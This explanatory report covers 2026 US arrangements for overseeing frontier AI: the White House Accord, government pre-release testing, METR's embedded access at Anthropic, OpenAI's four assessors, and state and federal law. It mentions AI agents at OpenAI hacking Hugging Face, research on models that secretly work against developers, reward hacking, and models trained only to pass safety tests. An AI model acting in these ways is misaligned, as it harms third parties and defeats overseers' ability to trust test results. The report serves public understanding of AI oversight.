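President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, the day before Quinnipiac published its results. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

The two-page accord calls for four layers of control over the most advanced models, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Under the accord, companies monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, with particular attention to hacking and to biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and so does an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board receives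 reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord's external auditor comes closest to what the poll asked about, but the auditor's job is to assess whether the company's own controls work, so only the testing is independent. A financial auditor, by contrast, compares a company's accounts with accounting rules that the company didn't write. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish shared standards, which auditors could apply across companies, though the industry would still be writing them. Gallup's 2025 survey suggests that many people would accept standards written by the industry.

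The accord creates no new legal duties. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing it and that Trump called it "morally binding". A company that ignored it would risk bad publicity and the president's displeasure, which may matter to a business that wants federal contracts or permission to export chips. The text leaves open the possibility of eventually turning the measures into law, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the agreement as a start.

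It also contained no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December with the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five deadlines:

| What each company committed to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to check the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
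| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and schedule for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet to review whether it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

The auditors may therefore start work a month before the minimum standards exist. They could spend that month learning how the company works or criticizing a draft, but they would have little to measure the company against. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The last commitment is weaker than the others. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that companies only "will aim to" hold the board meeting.

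At the time of the signing, Trump was also planning a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

### Government testing before release

The federal government also tests some models itself. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their AI systems with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would evaluate the systems' capabilities and security before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

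On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that extends this idea to other developers. According to the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the order sets up a voluntary framework under which the government may get access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. Part of the testing is a classified benchmarking process. The firm advises developers to allow for the 30 days when planning releases, and says the framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight.

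Under the White House AI framework, the government writes the standard and does the testing, but the public can't see the standard. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and its allies asked Trump to publish the framework. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) praises the administration's efforts but says the review process "must be public". Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon might help someone build one. That reason doesn't apply to the framework's basic rules, such as which models the government reviews and what it does when it finds a problem.

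An order that President Biden issued in 2023 made it mandatory for AI companies to give the government the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. Trump's own order goes further than Biden's in one respect, because government experts who have the model can run their own tests instead of relying on the ones the company chose.

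Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the June order. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said safety frameworks should continue to come from "democratic institutions", with advice from technical experts and the public (Associated Press report in Fortune, 2026).

### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic gave the six-member team equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks.

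Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company wants to be accountable to the public but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so METR sees the evidence and publishes conclusions. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require METR to remove certain categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

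METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* was an early test of these terms. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the period up to October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. It also said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the published report, saying it could help other developers speed up too. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgment.

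In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the commentator SE Gyges argues that METR doesn't deserve that trust as an independent check. Gyges writes that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center where some of those employees also work. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify METR.

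Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic published its terms. METR's public disagreement with the August risk report is some evidence that those ties don't keep it quiet. The objection about access is harder to answer, because Anthropic made its arrangement voluntarily and could end it, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners when it dislikes their findings.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" there too. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organizations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their assignments are narrower than that phrase suggests:

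- Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will examine whether training encourages such behavior, whether tests can provoke it, whether it occurs when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether monitoring would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehavior that OpenAI's own tests may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
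- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the team will report to both the company and the public.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

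Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms for publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

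Suppose an engineer mentions to Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the system's records. If the records are inconclusive and OpenAI declines to confirm the shutdown, Apollo can only say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive discussion with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Von Arx said employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that this kind of evaluation has no standards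 yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz thinks the four organizations were well chosen and credits OpenAI for acting voluntarily, but concludes that the program falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI says the program fulfills its commitments under the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. If so, a company can satisfy the accord with assessors who see only part of its work for a few weeks or months. OpenAI and Anthropic may then have little left to do before the deadline for hiring auditors.

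### State and federal law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The plan must describe how the company uses outside evaluators, and when the company releases a new model, it must disclose how far those evaluators were involved. But the act doesn't require companies to hire outside evaluators.

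The act's requirements are modest, but the state can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own published plan. If the plan says an outside organization will test every new model, skipping a test is a violation, though a company can avoid that risk by promising less.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties to publish safety plans and report incidents.

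Courts may also impose consequences under older laws. Duball describes a class action in California that accuses OpenAI of violating a state law against computer fraud when its agents hacked Hugging Face. The plaintiffs also cite the frontier AI act to argue that OpenAI can't defend itself by saying the agents acted on their own. A lawsuit can punish a company only after something has gone wrong, but the threat of one may make companies more careful. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

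The table compares the arrangements. It has no column for who can stop a release, because in every arrangement only the company can.

| Arrangement | Who writes the standard | Who tests | Who may publish | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The companies | The company, then an auditor it hires | Auditors report to the board; no stated duty to publish | None |
| June 2026 executive order | The federal government | The federal government | The process is confidential | None |
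| Anthropic's agreement with METR | No fixed standard | METR | METR, after removals by Anthropic | None |
| OpenAI's four assessors | No fixed standard; OpenAI agrees on the scope with each | The assessors | The assessors, after removals by OpenAI | None |
| California's frontier AI act | The company, on topics set by law | The company; outside evaluators are optional | The company must publish its plan and summaries of its assessments | Up to $1 million per violation |

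The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill, would come much closer to what the 86% supported. It would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a federal testing program before release and fine violators at least $1 million a day. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025, but it hasn't become law. At the end of September 2026, Duball described Congress as at an impasse on AI. The Republican House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that technological change had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". Democrats won both houses in November, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house.

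Congress hasn't overridden state laws either. Some Republicans tried and failed to attach a moratorium on state AI regulation to bills that Congress had to pass (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*). In December 2025, Trump responded with an executive order that directs federal agencies to act against such laws. According to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025), the order sets up a task force to challenge them in court and threatens to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. They expect it to face legal hurdles. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so California's act stays in force unless a court or Congress overrides it.

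In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to replace state AI laws with national rules without creating a new regulator, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), a summary in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Congress hasn't enacted the proposed framework.

### The case against binding rules

The administration's main argument is that the United States has to stay ahead of other countries, especially China. The December 2025 order aims to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI through "minimally burdensome" national rules. The White House fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also lists continued global leadership in AI among the order's purposes. Trump also treats AI as a source of investment and jobs, according to the Bloomberg article in Claims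 Journal.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, wrote shortly before the June order that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America" and singled out state legislatures as an obstacle. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the signing of the accord, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

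Trump also objected that day that the models' complexity makes them very hard for outsiders to examine. He credited the companies with "tremendous self-policing" and said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who misuse AI. His point about complexity is hard to reconcile with the accord, which relies on outsiders to examine the companies' controls. Law enforcement can pursue a criminal who uses AI to build a weapon, but it is less suited to preventing an accident during a company's own tests.

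The argument about China applies most strongly to rules that would cause long delays, and less to a law that only makes the accord's checks mandatory. Companies that keep their promises would already be doing the same work, so a law would take them little extra time, apart from paperwork and legal disputes. It would mainly affect companies that break their promises or never signed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said after the signing that there was "no conflict" between innovation and safety. If Huang is right, the administration has less reason to fear that the country would lose its lead because of safety requirements.

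### The case for binding rules, and a doubt about timing

Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued after the signing that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the harm. Pascal said the race leads AI developers to make unsafe decisions, while the American people bear the consequences. Events at OpenAI give this argument some support. The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that, months before the attack on Hugging Face, the company had ignored warnings from its own staff about the security of its models. The accord's second layer, an internal safety team, helps only if executives listen to such warnings.

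A legal requirement could still cover the wrong stage of development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release couldn't have prevented the attack, because it happened much earlier in development. The June order's 30 days of access come too late for the same reason, and a law that only let the government block a release would too. Apollo wants outside evaluators inside the company throughout development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it earns money from such work, but the timing of the attack supports the conclusion.

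The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra raises a different doubt in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra considers auditing valuable but thinks the science is less developed than the discussion assumes. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report their models' scores on safety tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. An auditor can confirm that a company ran a test without knowing whether the result means the model is safe. Cotra proposes that companies publish more of their evidence about risk so that researchers can develop real standards.

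On this view, a law passed now could require companies to submit to outside inspection, publish their evidence and report accidents, but it couldn't yet set a reliable pass mark for the danger of losing control of AI. For some other risks, testers can measure more directly what a model can do, for example by asking it to break into a test computer.

### Who used the poll

Bloomberg was among the first to bring the poll into this debate. In an article published in Claims Journal on 1 October, it reported the 86% alongside the accord of two days earlier and wrote that Trump's "hands-off approach" was under growing pressure. Readers could easily take the 86% as an opinion of the accord, which respondents couldn't have known about. The article also included a figure that supports the president's side, the 69% who want to stay ahead of China. International Business Times led with the question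 about human survival instead.

Quinnipiac commentator Tamilla Triantoro said in the release that winning local support for data centers and other infrastructure "may become one of the industry's most immediate challenges". Her point concerns where companies can build, which independent safety standards would do little to change.
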